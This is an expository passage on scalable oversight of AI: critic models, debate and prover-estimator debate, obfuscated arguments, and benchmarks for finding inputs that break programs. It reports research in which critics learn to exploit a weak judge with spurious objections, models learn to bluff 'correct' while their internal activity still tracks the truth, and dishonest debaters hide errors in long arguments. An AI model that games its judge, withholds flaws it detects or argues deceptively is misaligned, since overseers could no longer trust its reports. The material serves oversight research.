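Making a critic more suspicious can make it less accurate on sound work. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice faults in the questions and images they receive, found that models that catch more errors can also raise more false alarms. A critic can also be too strict and too lenient within the same project. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for open mathematical problems, in which a critic stopped most wrong proofs. But the critic accepted one that relied on a claim its references didn't prove, and kept rejecting a different proof that human referees judged correct apart from minor revisions.

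On a third problem, a critic that had followed the work from the start accepted unfinished proofs at seven stages. A new critic that hadn't seen the earlier work rejected all of them. Starting with a new critic each time is an easy precaution, though it doesn't help if every copy of the critic misses the same errors.

The judge can't always tell which criticisms are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI models' reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist wrote that a model had found a major issue that none of the human reviewers had mentioned. Another, who admitted to not being an expert in the analysis, trusted the critic without confirming the flaw, writing that "this critique seems valid to me".

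Training can make spurious criticisms more common because it rewards any criticism the judge accepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites an experiment on mathematics problems in which a critic learned to exploit a weaker judge model with spurious objections. The proposer's answers still became more accurate during training, so a critic can be useful overall even when the judge can't trust all its objections.

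### Paying only for flaws that can be confirmed

A judge that can't follow the critic's reasoning can ask for evidence that a machine can check, such as an input that makes a program fail. But the critic also needs a way to report that it found nothing wrong, and no single input can show that a program is correct. What the critic learns then depends on the reward for each report.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with small language models that had to judge short Python functions. One function was meant to calculate a term in a sequence as a + (n − 1)d, but an altered version used a + (n − 2)d. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the original gives 9 and the altered version gives 7. A model earned a reward r if it answered "buggy" and supplied these numbers, because a checker could run both versions and see the difference. A model that answered "correct" earned a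 reward b without any check. The researchers gave this reward even when the answer was false, to imitate bugs that ordinary tests miss.

On a buggy program, answering "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns b. Looking for a counterexample earns r only if the model finds a valid one, so a model that succeeds with probability p earns pr on average. Training should therefore favour searching when pr is greater than b, and bluffing when it is less. For one of the models, which succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, a valid counterexample would have to earn at least 1 ÷ 0.735, or about 1.36, times as much as an unchecked "correct".

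The researchers tested this prediction on code and on logic puzzles, where the model had to prove that a conclusion didn't follow. In every run with pr above b, the model ended up bluffing on fewer than 80% of the flawed cases. On code, both models learned to bluff when pr was 0.95 times b and to report bugs when it was twice b. At 1.25 times b, they bluffed on almost every buggy program early in training, and their bluffing was still declining when training ended. Half of the programs were correct, and learning to call those correct initially made the models call the buggy ones correct too.

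A model can also escape bluffing by getting better at the search. On one set of logic puzzles, all four runs recovered at 0.95 times b, because p rose during training until searching earned more reward than bluffing. The researchers compared runs like these with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start, but at random, whether or not the model's evidence was valid. All nine lottery runs that started below the threshold ended in bluffing, so checking the evidence mattered apart from the average size of the reward.

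Rewarding counterexamples too heavily caused a different problem. When pr was three times b, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs after training, down from 80% and 74% before. Calling a correct program buggy never earned a reward, because no valid counterexample existed. But as the models learned to call buggy programs buggy, they also began to call more correct programs buggy. So a critic can learn to report spurious flaws even if the checker never accepts one. When pr was twice b, both models recognised about as many correct programs after training as before.

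Models that had learned to bluff still carried information about the truth. Before training one model on the logic puzzles, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity. After the model had begun to bluff, the same classifier still ranked a true conclusion above a false one at least 92% of the time. This resembles the gap in Saunders's experiment and suggests that a critic may detect a flaw without reporting it. The largest of these models had 3.8 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each code experiment once, so the exact ratios may not carry over to larger systems.

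The checker in this experiment had a correct version of every program to compare against. Other checkers have less reliable answer keys. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that had been marked wrong on six widely used physics tests.

| Source of the marked error | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 |
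| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 |
| Mistake by the model | 19 |
| Total | 308 |

In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the reference answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit. Another question was about the energy of a magnetic system but did not specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the resulting answers differ by a factor of four.

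After the physicists repaired or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 47% to 79%, although only 116 of the 202 questions remained. For four of the six tests, the physicists looked only at questions where all of the model's attempts had been marked wrong, so the audit doesn't show how often wrong answers are marked correct on those tests. But training a critic on the original marks would often reward it for rejecting correct physics.

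### Debate

Someone who understands the proposal may be able to show that a criticism is spurious by replying to it. In the geometry example, the proposer could have asked the critic which of the 17 circles were the same. If the critic couldn't name two, the judge would have had good reason to dismiss the objection.

In the basic form of debate, a critic attacks a proposal, the proposer defends it, and they take turns until a judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested in 2018 that developers could train AI systems this way, rewarding whichever side wins. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so honest arguments would tend to win.

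Debate favours answers that a debater can explain. An earlier version of the FindTheFlaws paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), uses the example of guessing the next word in a document. A model may rightly favour one word because of many small patterns that it can't describe. If another word is easier to argue for, training on debates may teach the model to choose that one instead. The same could happen with any good idea that comes from intuition.

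Earlier experiments found that debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Elasky and Nakasako tested a harder case, in which the judge could see the whole problem but was a weaker model than the debaters. The problems were programming tasks and visual puzzles, so the researchers knew which solutions were correct. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a model argues for its solution without an opponent.

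The judge was less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in one, with no clear difference in the other four. The judge benefited from seeing a stronger model's solutions, but seeing them without any arguments usually worked at least as well as either debate or consultancy.

The worst results came when two debaters had each written a faulty program. The judge could reject both, but it reached the right verdict only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think that two confident debaters answering each other's objections led the judge to assume that one of them was right. If so, the exchange of criticisms made the flaws harder for the judge to see.

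Some results were better for debate. When the researchers generated four versions of each speech and used the one that scored best, a debate between one proposer and one critic raised the judge's accuracy on the puzzles to 80%, compared with 75% for consultancy. On the hardest questions, having a critic made the proposer's own answers 18 percentage points more accurate than in consultancy. Debaters' disagreements often exposed faults in the programming test. Of its 1,140 tasks, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Fixing these faults raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 points, far more than any form of debate did.

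*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain why results have been mixed. It compared consultancy with debate between a proposer and a critic, using code and logic problems and five pairs of debaters and weaker judges. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and debate made no difference. Those judges were also much less likely to check anything when a critic was added, as they treated its objections as testimony.

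These are close to the two conditions for using a critic at all, and developers can test for both before relying on one. People may meet the second condition more easily than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate led human judges, but not weaker AI judges, to correct their mistakes. Experiments that use a weaker model in place of a person may therefore underestimate how much debate helps people.

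Most of this evidence comes from models that had no debate training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that debate training made models less likely to exploit an AI judge's mistakes than ordinary training on the judge's feedback did. But the critic that learned to make spurious objections had also gone through debate training, so the outcome seems to depend on the details of the training. Even a well-trained critic and a careful judge would not be enough when a long argument contains an error that neither debater can locate.

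## Wrong arguments whose error neither side can locate

A critic who knows from another source that a long argument's conclusion is false can be certain the argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. They reported them in 2020, after testing debate with people, and offered no remedy.

### Debates about physics

In these tests, two people argued for different answers to a physics question in front of a judge who knew less physics than they did. The questions were about things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. To qualify, judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they could follow an argument but probably couldn't work out the answer themselves.

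Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, or said something ambiguous and decided later what they had meant. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop this. Each debater had to state definite claims, and the next round would concern one disputed claim. A debater could also question a stand-in for the opponent, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. If the stand-in and the opponent explained the statement differently, the judge would see the inconsistency.

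The new rules didn't help against long arguments in which nearly every step was correct. Barnes and Christiano thought a dishonest debater could produce such an argument for every physics question they had studied. The honest debater knew the right answer, and so knew that some step had to be wrong, but each time the argument was split in half, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong, and the debate halves the argument ten times to leave one step for the judge to check. An honest debater who has to guess which half contains the error will reach it in one out of 1,024 debates on average. In the others, the judge examines a correct step and has no reason to doubt the argument.

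The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones may be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments and already had about 30 steps. A mistake in any of many steps could have ruined the whole argument. The debaters disagreed very little about individual steps. Their largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

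One debater may tell the judge that a long argument is sound, while the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. Checking a few steps is unlikely to show the judge who is right, because almost every step is correct even in an obfuscated argument.

The experiments don't show how hard these mistakes were to find. A reader asked whether other experts had looked for them and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

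### Knowing that a number has factors without knowing what they are

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if N is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 leaves a remainder of 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 83 and 97.

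In the example, the honest debater says that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors, and offers the result of a test like this one with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so we only need to consider the range up to the square root, which includes X. The two claims can't both be true, but to identify the false one, the honest debater has to know which side of X the smaller factor is on. Someone who could always tell could keep choosing a new X in the middle of the remaining range and find the factor after about a thousand halvings. The honest debater would therefore need to be able to factor RSA-2048, which is meant to be practically impossible. The mistakes in the Wrong Proof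 problem's false proofs are hidden in much the same way.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but that it is hard to tell which, so both sides sound alike.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. Proving that the test works is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so if the proof contained a mistake, a capable opponent should be able to point to it. But failing to find a factor is no evidence that there isn't one. The honest debater might be able to explain this to the judge, who could then disregard any argument that relies on nobody finding a factor. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof, which seems a fair question when the proof is short.

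The physics arguments had no such obvious difference between them. Barnes and Christiano also pointed out that people have believed incorrect proofs for years, so even when experts find no mistake, that can be weak evidence that there is none.

### What debaters with limited computing power can support

When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they proved that it could in principle settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need exponential time. The judge would follow only one path through an enormous argument. Barnes and Christiano's new rules extended this result to NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

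Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the step to attack. Nobody expected real debaters to have this power, but researchers hoped that a trained model would have learned shortcuts for finding that step.

Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA (Merlin–Arthur). A problem is in MA if a powerful but untrusted prover, Merlin, can write out a proof of every "yes" answer that an ordinary checker, Arthur, can check quickly with only a small chance of error. MA is like NP, except that Arthur can use random spot checks. In practice, the debaters can support a conclusion only if someone could write out and check the whole argument for it within the debaters' computing budget.

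But if the whole argument fits in the budget, an elaborate debate may be unnecessary. Both sides can write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge can check every step. One reader proposed a similar method, in which each debater quotes unsupported passages from the other's written argument. The researchers replied that they expected to run debate much like this in practice, but that it would work only for arguments short enough to write down.

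Random checks can be enough for some larger arguments. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 pieces of evidence and is false only if at least 100 of them are false. If the conclusion is false, 50 random checks have about a 99.5% chance of finding a false piece. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this robust, or by arguments small enough to check in full.

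Part of the difficulty is that experts often can't explain their reasons to a layperson. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach to a new problem will get messy and another won't. When a reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious, the reply was that the suspicion might rest on this kind of feeling. The same problem affects iterated amplification, where someone may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Telling such a split from a good one sometimes requires working through the whole tree of subquestions.

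### Making the prover say what is wrong

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which the critic doesn't have to locate the mistake. The prover answers a yes-or-no question and argues for the answer. The other debater, the estimator, says only how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The prover receives a small opening reward if a random draw using this probability matches its answer.
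2. The prover says whether the probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program draws an answer to each subclaim at random, using these probabilities, and works out what the answers imply for the original question. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
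5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with higher stakes. In the last round, the claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict takes the place of the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator gives a probability of 30% and the prover claims this is too low. The prover then gains 0.7 units if the result is "yes" and loses 0.3 if it is "no". If "yes" comes up 30% of the time, the prover gains nothing on average.

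Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime, splits the range of possible factors into ten parts, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator correctly gives the overall claim a probability of 0%. It cannot determine which part contains the smaller prime factor, so it gives each of the ten subclaims a probability of 90%, with the condition that exactly one is false. Every random draw of truth values for the subclaims then includes one false subclaim, which is consistent with the 0%.

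The prover now has to earn a reward by challenging one of the 90% estimates. If it picks a subclaim at random and says its estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 units nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so its average gain is zero. Only a prover that knew something about where the factor was could do better. A prover that had admitted at the start that RSA-2048 has factors would have received the opening reward.

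Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two theorems about this game. In the July 2026 version, both depend on the number of rounds, d, and on a number ρ (rho) that measures how fragile the argument is. The opening reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round until they reach 1.

**Completeness.** If the prover knows the right answers to all the subclaims and its argument is stable enough, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by telling the truth, no matter how much computing power the estimator has.

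**Soundness.** For any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to c/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small margin, where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a truthful prover can earn at least 1/256 on average. A prover that answers 70% of questions correctly can earn only a little over 0.7/256 against a good estimator. Training for reward should therefore favour correct answers. These are averages, so the judge can't tell from a single debate who was right.

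Soundness holds even when the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated. A truthful prover without a stable argument may fail to win, but a dishonest prover doesn't benefit from making an unstable argument.

The soundness theorem has two practical weaknesses. The bound on the estimator's size grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find the estimator. It starts with a poor estimator and repeatedly corrects it by comparing its estimates with the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can run this procedure, because getting the truth would take exponential computing power. With a good estimator, the critic wouldn't have to search for the flaw, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

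### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors about the subclaims grow by a factor of at most ρ when they combine. If the estimate for every subclaim is within one percentage point of the truth, the estimate they imply for the main claim must be within ρ points.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. With 99 papers, 50 make a majority.

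| Argument | Subclaims that must fail to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support the claim | 17 | About 4 |
| 50 of the 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 |
| The claim needs all 99 papers | 1 | 99 |

In the first case, if the estimator has a 1% doubt about each of the 66 papers, an average of 0.66 papers will be wrong. Overturning the majority takes 17 wrong papers, and the chance of that is at most 0.66 ÷ 17, or about 3.9%. With only 50 supporting papers, one wrong paper is enough. If no two papers are ever wrong together, the 1% doubts add up to a 50% chance that the majority fails.

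A truthful prover needs stability because the estimator may lie too. Suppose a claim is certainly true, but the estimator gives it a probability of 70% to make the prover less likely to receive the opening reward. If the argument rests on 50 papers out of 99, the estimator can support this lie with an error of only 0.6 percentage points on each paper, which gives the prover almost nothing to attack. If the argument rests on 66 papers, the estimator must be wrong about at least one of them by 7.7 percentage points or more.

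The rising stakes offset the shrinking errors. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the estimator gains 0.3 × 1/256 from the 30-point lie. If it gives honest estimates in the next round, it loses 0.3 × 1/64 for the inconsistency. If it keeps lying, its error about some subclaim must be at least a quarter as large, but the stakes are four times higher, so it loses at least as much by stopping a round later. Whenever the estimator stops lying, or the human judge exposes the lie, it loses at least four times what it gained.

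Stability does not reduce the work of checking an ordinary step-by-step proof. If a proof has 1,024 steps and all of them are necessary, each split into halves has ρ = 2. Ten rounds of halving then give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is as much work as checking every step.

Brown-Cohen and Irving explained in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that people can make an argument more stable by supporting each basic claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The judge then needs some reason to believe the evidence is independent. Sixty-six papers that all used the same faulty data would amount to one piece of evidence. Whether people can reliably recognise independent evidence, and how often they can find enough of it, were open questions.

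### An error in the proof

The first version of *Avoiding Obfuscation*, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem, in the definition of stability. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026.

The original definition allowed small doubts about each subclaim, but only if they stayed small whatever the answers to earlier subclaims were. This excluded linked doubts. Suppose the estimator gives each of the 66 papers a 10% chance of being wrong. If the doubts are independent, 17 or more papers will be wrong only about once in 5,000 debates, so the majority looks very safe. But the rules also allow estimates in which papers tend to fail together. If they fail in groups of 17, each paper can still have a 10% chance of being wrong while the majority fails 39% of the time. The corrected definition covers linked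 doubts and allows errors to grow from one level to the next, whereas the original required them to shrink.

Careful readers had examined the paper, which is itself about mistakes that are hard to locate. Its acknowledgments thank six people for detailed comments and Barnes for probing the stability requirement in particular. They also credit Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions. The original definition looks reasonable by itself, and the flaw appears only when one compares it with the answers the rules allow the estimator to give. The flaw was global, and an example with 66 papers is enough to show it to someone who has never seen the proof.

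The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler debate in October 2026. The critic no longer estimates probabilities. It can either show that the prover's argument is too fragile, which makes the prover lose at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. If the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and most of the 99 actually don't, at least 17 of the 66 are false examples, so a random choice finds one at least a quarter of the time.

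Over three rounds, the chance of reaching a claim the judge can recognise as false is at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 300 repetitions would therefore catch a dishonest prover 99% of the time, while the full argument contains 99³, or about 970,000, basic claims. For arguments that aren't simple majorities, the critic can calculate how often to choose each subclaim without knowing which ones are false.

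Li and colleagues proved that this works on every question, not just on average, and that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also proved that no method can do much better if it can only ask people for their judgments, because the number of questions has to grow roughly as ρᵈ. To need fewer questions, a method would have to use something about how people reach their judgments, or some limitation of the dishonest debater. These rules make flaws easy to find by rejecting any argument that a few hidden flaws could overturn. As with Christiano's suggestion of asking for a taller pile of sand, this disadvantages honest provers who have no sturdier argument.

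### How much the theorems settle

Barnes made much the same point about the first version in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. The technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide up an argument. She found the title's claim to avoid obfuscation a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, who had commented on a draft of the paper, asked why. He thought the result should matter a good deal to anyone who hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the honest prover's ability to win. He also asked whether Barnes was worried that the efficient estimator exists only in theory. She replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the original task was to distinguish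 obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. She didn't think the new rules solved the examples in her 2020 post.

This seems right, and the corrected theorems don't change it. Barnes had understood the original definition to rule out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected version allows these arguments, but may require as much work as checking every step.

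Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable if it turned out to be rare. Obfuscated arguments might be hard to construct for most claims, or it might be that people who know something can usually find a short, stable argument for it. She suspected that the honest debaters in her experiments could have made more use of independent lines of evidence. But she thought exceptions were easy to find, and mentioned Christiano's example of translation without a teacher. A model that has learned a language only from untranslated text may be able to translate a sentence correctly without having a short argument for the translation.

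She also hoped to find a way to tell whether the debaters would know where to look if there were a mistake. Mathematicians can often judge quickly whether a proposed lemma in the proof of a primality test is correct, but they have no similar intuition about whether a 617-digit number has a factor in a given range. A judge who could tell these cases apart could trust some long, fragile arguments without checking every step.

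Irving agreed with her assessment. He thought later debate experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, so few people had looked into it closely. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and she wanted success to mean reaching the right answer very reliably, not just beating another method by a significant margin. Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by having debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof. An honest debater would have to explain what makes a proof natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

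Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with similar abilities and knowledge, such as two copies of one model, and that the estimator should also be able to see the prover's thoughts or the information it was given. A stronger or very different model acting as prover may be able to exploit mistakes in the estimates that the estimator can't anticipate.

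### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game, using a simplified version of its rewards. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long passages. Both debaters started as copies of the same small Llama model, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and stronger commercial models replaced the human judge.

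They trained the estimator directly to give accurate probabilities. Its penalty was the square of the difference between its estimate and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so estimating 50% every time would give a penalty of 0.25 per claim. They updated the estimator five times for each update to the prover, because the theory requires the estimator to respond well to whatever the prover is doing.

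Neither model learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its penalties varied widely throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. With the larger models, the rewards stayed near zero and the estimates were still erratic.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter models, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it was given the passage. A prover that could tell true subclaims from false ones should have been able to exploit this, since 50% is always far from the truth. But this prover could hardly produce a sensible argument. Its first subclaim misrepresented the main claim, and the next wasn't directly connected to the first.

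Guan and Hou concluded that rewards which favour honesty in theory may not lead ordinary training to honest play. They also concluded that the failure wasn't just a matter of scale, but their experiments don't establish this. The models were small even for 2026, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds of training. A model that can't divide a reading question into relevant parts would probably fail at any game that requires this.

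Guan and Hou showed that the estimator in the soundness theorem can be hard to obtain, even with direct training on the right answers. They didn't regard their results as refuting the theory, and they didn't test obfuscation itself. Their debates were short, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. They proposed first getting the estimator to give reliable probabilities, then training the two models together, and only then trying long arguments with hidden mistakes.

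## Finding inputs that break a program

A judge can confirm that an input breaks a program just by running the program on it, so researchers can measure how well models find flaws in programs without relying on anyone's opinion of the model's criticism.

Suppose a program tries to make a sum of money from as few coins as possible by always taking the largest coin that fits. This always works with coins worth 1, 5 and 10, but with coins worth 1, 3 and 4, the program makes 6 from 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses only two coins. Anyone can confirm this counterexample in seconds, but to find it, someone has to suspect that unusual coin values matter.

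### REFUTE

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, built a test called REFUTE from 324 wrong programs, each submitted for a different problem on Codeforces, a programming contest website. A model received the problem and the wrong program, and had to write code that would print an input that would break the program. Writing code let it produce inputs far too long to type out, such as a network with 100,000 points. A checker confirmed that the input obeyed the problem's rules, then ran the wrong program and a correct one on it. The model succeeded if their outputs differed.

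OpenAI's o3-mini, set to think for as long as it could, broke about 9% of the programs. Judging by its contest rating, it could solve about 49% of the same problems from scratch. DeepSeek-R1 also broke at most 9%, though its rating implied that it could solve 44%. Letting the models run code as they worked raised R1's score from 5.8% to 8.6% but lowered o3-mini's from 8.6% to 6.8%.

Showing the models a correct solution barely helped either. With one to read, o3-mini's score rose from 8.6% to 9.3%, and R1's fell. In another experiment, the models wrote a random input generator and a slow, simple solution, then searched for an input on which the simple solution and the wrong program disagreed. About a third of these searches ended with an input that didn't break the program, mostly because the model's simple solution was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 broke 4.0% of the programs this way, and 15.1% when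 it could run the official solution and compare outputs with that instead. So part of its difficulty was working out the right answer for each input, as well as thinking of inputs to try.

### How the sample was chosen

Sinha and colleagues concluded that falsifying a solution can be harder for a model than producing one. The comparison behind their apparent fivefold gap isn't fair.

The researchers inferred the models' solve rates from Codeforces ratings rather than having the models solve these problems. Codeforces rates contestants and problems on one scale. A contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as theirs, and about one chance in eleven of solving one rated 400 points higher. The inferred rates are reasonable estimates, but a model's rating comes from other problems.

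The choice of wrong programs matters more. For each problem, the researchers looked for a program that had passed all the official tests before another contestant broke it. If there wasn't one, they preferred programs that passed many tests before failing, with a small bonus for programs by experts. They then removed 58 of the 403 programs, or 14%, because random inputs broke them within a minute, and another 21 because their authors had added the bugs on purpose.

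Like any catch rate, the score depends on the mix of flaws. A model that notices only obvious mistakes will do much worse on programs chosen for their subtle flaws than on programs chosen at random. REFUTE compares the models' chances of solving a typical problem with their chances of breaking some of the most deceptive wrong answers to it.

Removing the 58 easy programs can't explain the whole gap. If the researchers had kept them and o3-mini had broken every one, its score would have risen to about 23%, still less than half its implied solve rate. Picking the subtlest program for each problem may have had a larger effect, but nobody measured how many ordinary wrong submissions these models could break. The best two models broke only about 4% of the programs that had passed every official test.

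A large collection of ordinary wrong programs would have the opposite bias, because many of them contain the same few mistakes. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, recorded which official tests each wrong program failed, then chose programs whose failures overlapped as little as possible. This kept less than 2% of the original submissions. Tests written by the best combination of model and method caught about 60% of the remaining programs. A score for finding bugs therefore means little unless the reader knows how the bugs were chosen.

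### Solving and breaking the same problems

A fairer comparison tests the same models on both solving problems and breaking programs. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with data from the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese website for competitive programmers. UOJ lets users attack any program that has passed all the tests. If an attack succeeds, the website adds the breaking input to its tests and reruns every accepted program for that problem. The researchers collected 1,046 programs that had passed the standard tests before a user broke them, and 479 that had failed them. Each model had one attempt at each task.

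| Model | Problems solved | Broke programs that failed the standard tests | Broke programs that passed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 52% | 38% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 21% | 46% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19% | 40% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 31% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7% | 12% | 9% |

Every model had a higher success rate at breaking programs than at solving problems, but the solving test included extra problems, many of them very hard. Other figures from the experiment allow a closer comparison. Gemini broke 60% of the programs in the last column when it had solved the problem itself, 30% when it hadn't, and 44% overall. This implies that it had solved the problem for about 48% of these programs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, broke 20% of the programs and, by the same calculation, had solved the problem for 19%.

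On these problems, breaking a program was about as hard as solving the problem, even though every program had passed the standard tests. REFUTE, by contrast, reported a fivefold gap. Programs like these are among the hardest to break, so breaking a typical wrong program is probably easier than solving the problem.

Gemini's 30% also matters for oversight because it shows that an evaluator can catch some flaws in solutions to problems it can't solve. But Gemini failed to break 40% of the wrong programs for problems it could solve, so being able to solve a problem didn't guarantee that it could find someone else's mistake.

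Xu and colleagues also had the models repair 216 of the programs that had passed the standard tests. Gemini both broke and repaired 62, broke 37 that it couldn't repair, and repaired 42 that it couldn't break. Some repairs seem to have come from recognising a familiar pattern. For example, a program may calculate the remainder of a − b after division by m, which in many programming languages can be negative when a is smaller than b. A model may add the standard correction without working out an input that makes a − b negative, in which case it can't prove to a judge that the program is wrong.

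Newer models are much better at finding breaking inputs. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same UOJ programs without telling the models that the programs were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 broke 77% of the programs that had failed the standard tests and 67% of those that had passed them. The best model broke 77% of those that had passed. REFUTE's 9% measures what models could do in early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones.

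A test of only wrong programs can't show how often a model rejects correct ones. Deng and colleagues therefore built another test from 900 programs for problems in the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, a third of them correct. On the harder problems, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 88% of the wrong programs but gave the right verdict on only 82% of all programs, so it must have rejected more than a quarter of the correct ones. An evaluator that rejects a program only when given an input that breaks it can ignore most of these false alarms.

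### Attacking one particular program

CodeHacker (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a system of AI agents that tries to break individual programs. An input that breaks a program counts only if the problem allows it, so the system first tries to get illegal inputs past the program that checks them, and fixes any gaps it finds. It does the same for the program that checks answers. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

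One agent then reads the target program and tests for suspected flaws using small inputs. For example, to check whether the program fails on networks with unconnected parts, the agent can run it on two isolated points. Other agents turn a confirmed flaw into a full-sized attack, generate extreme inputs, or exploit known weaknesses in how some programs compare text. If an attack fails, the system revises it and tries again.

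With DeepSeek V3.2, CodeHacker broke 65% of the programs it targeted. When the researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to 24%. The targeted programs had all passed the tests in a public collection but failed the contests' own tests. Shi and colleagues write that breaking a program is often no easier than solving the problem, but their experiments weren't designed to compare the two.

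The attacks also made the public tests stricter. After the researchers added them, the tests rejected about 96% of wrong programs, up from about 85%, and still accepted about 96% of correct ones. An input that breaks one program can thus catch the same mistake in later programs with almost no extra work.

### Training models to write tests

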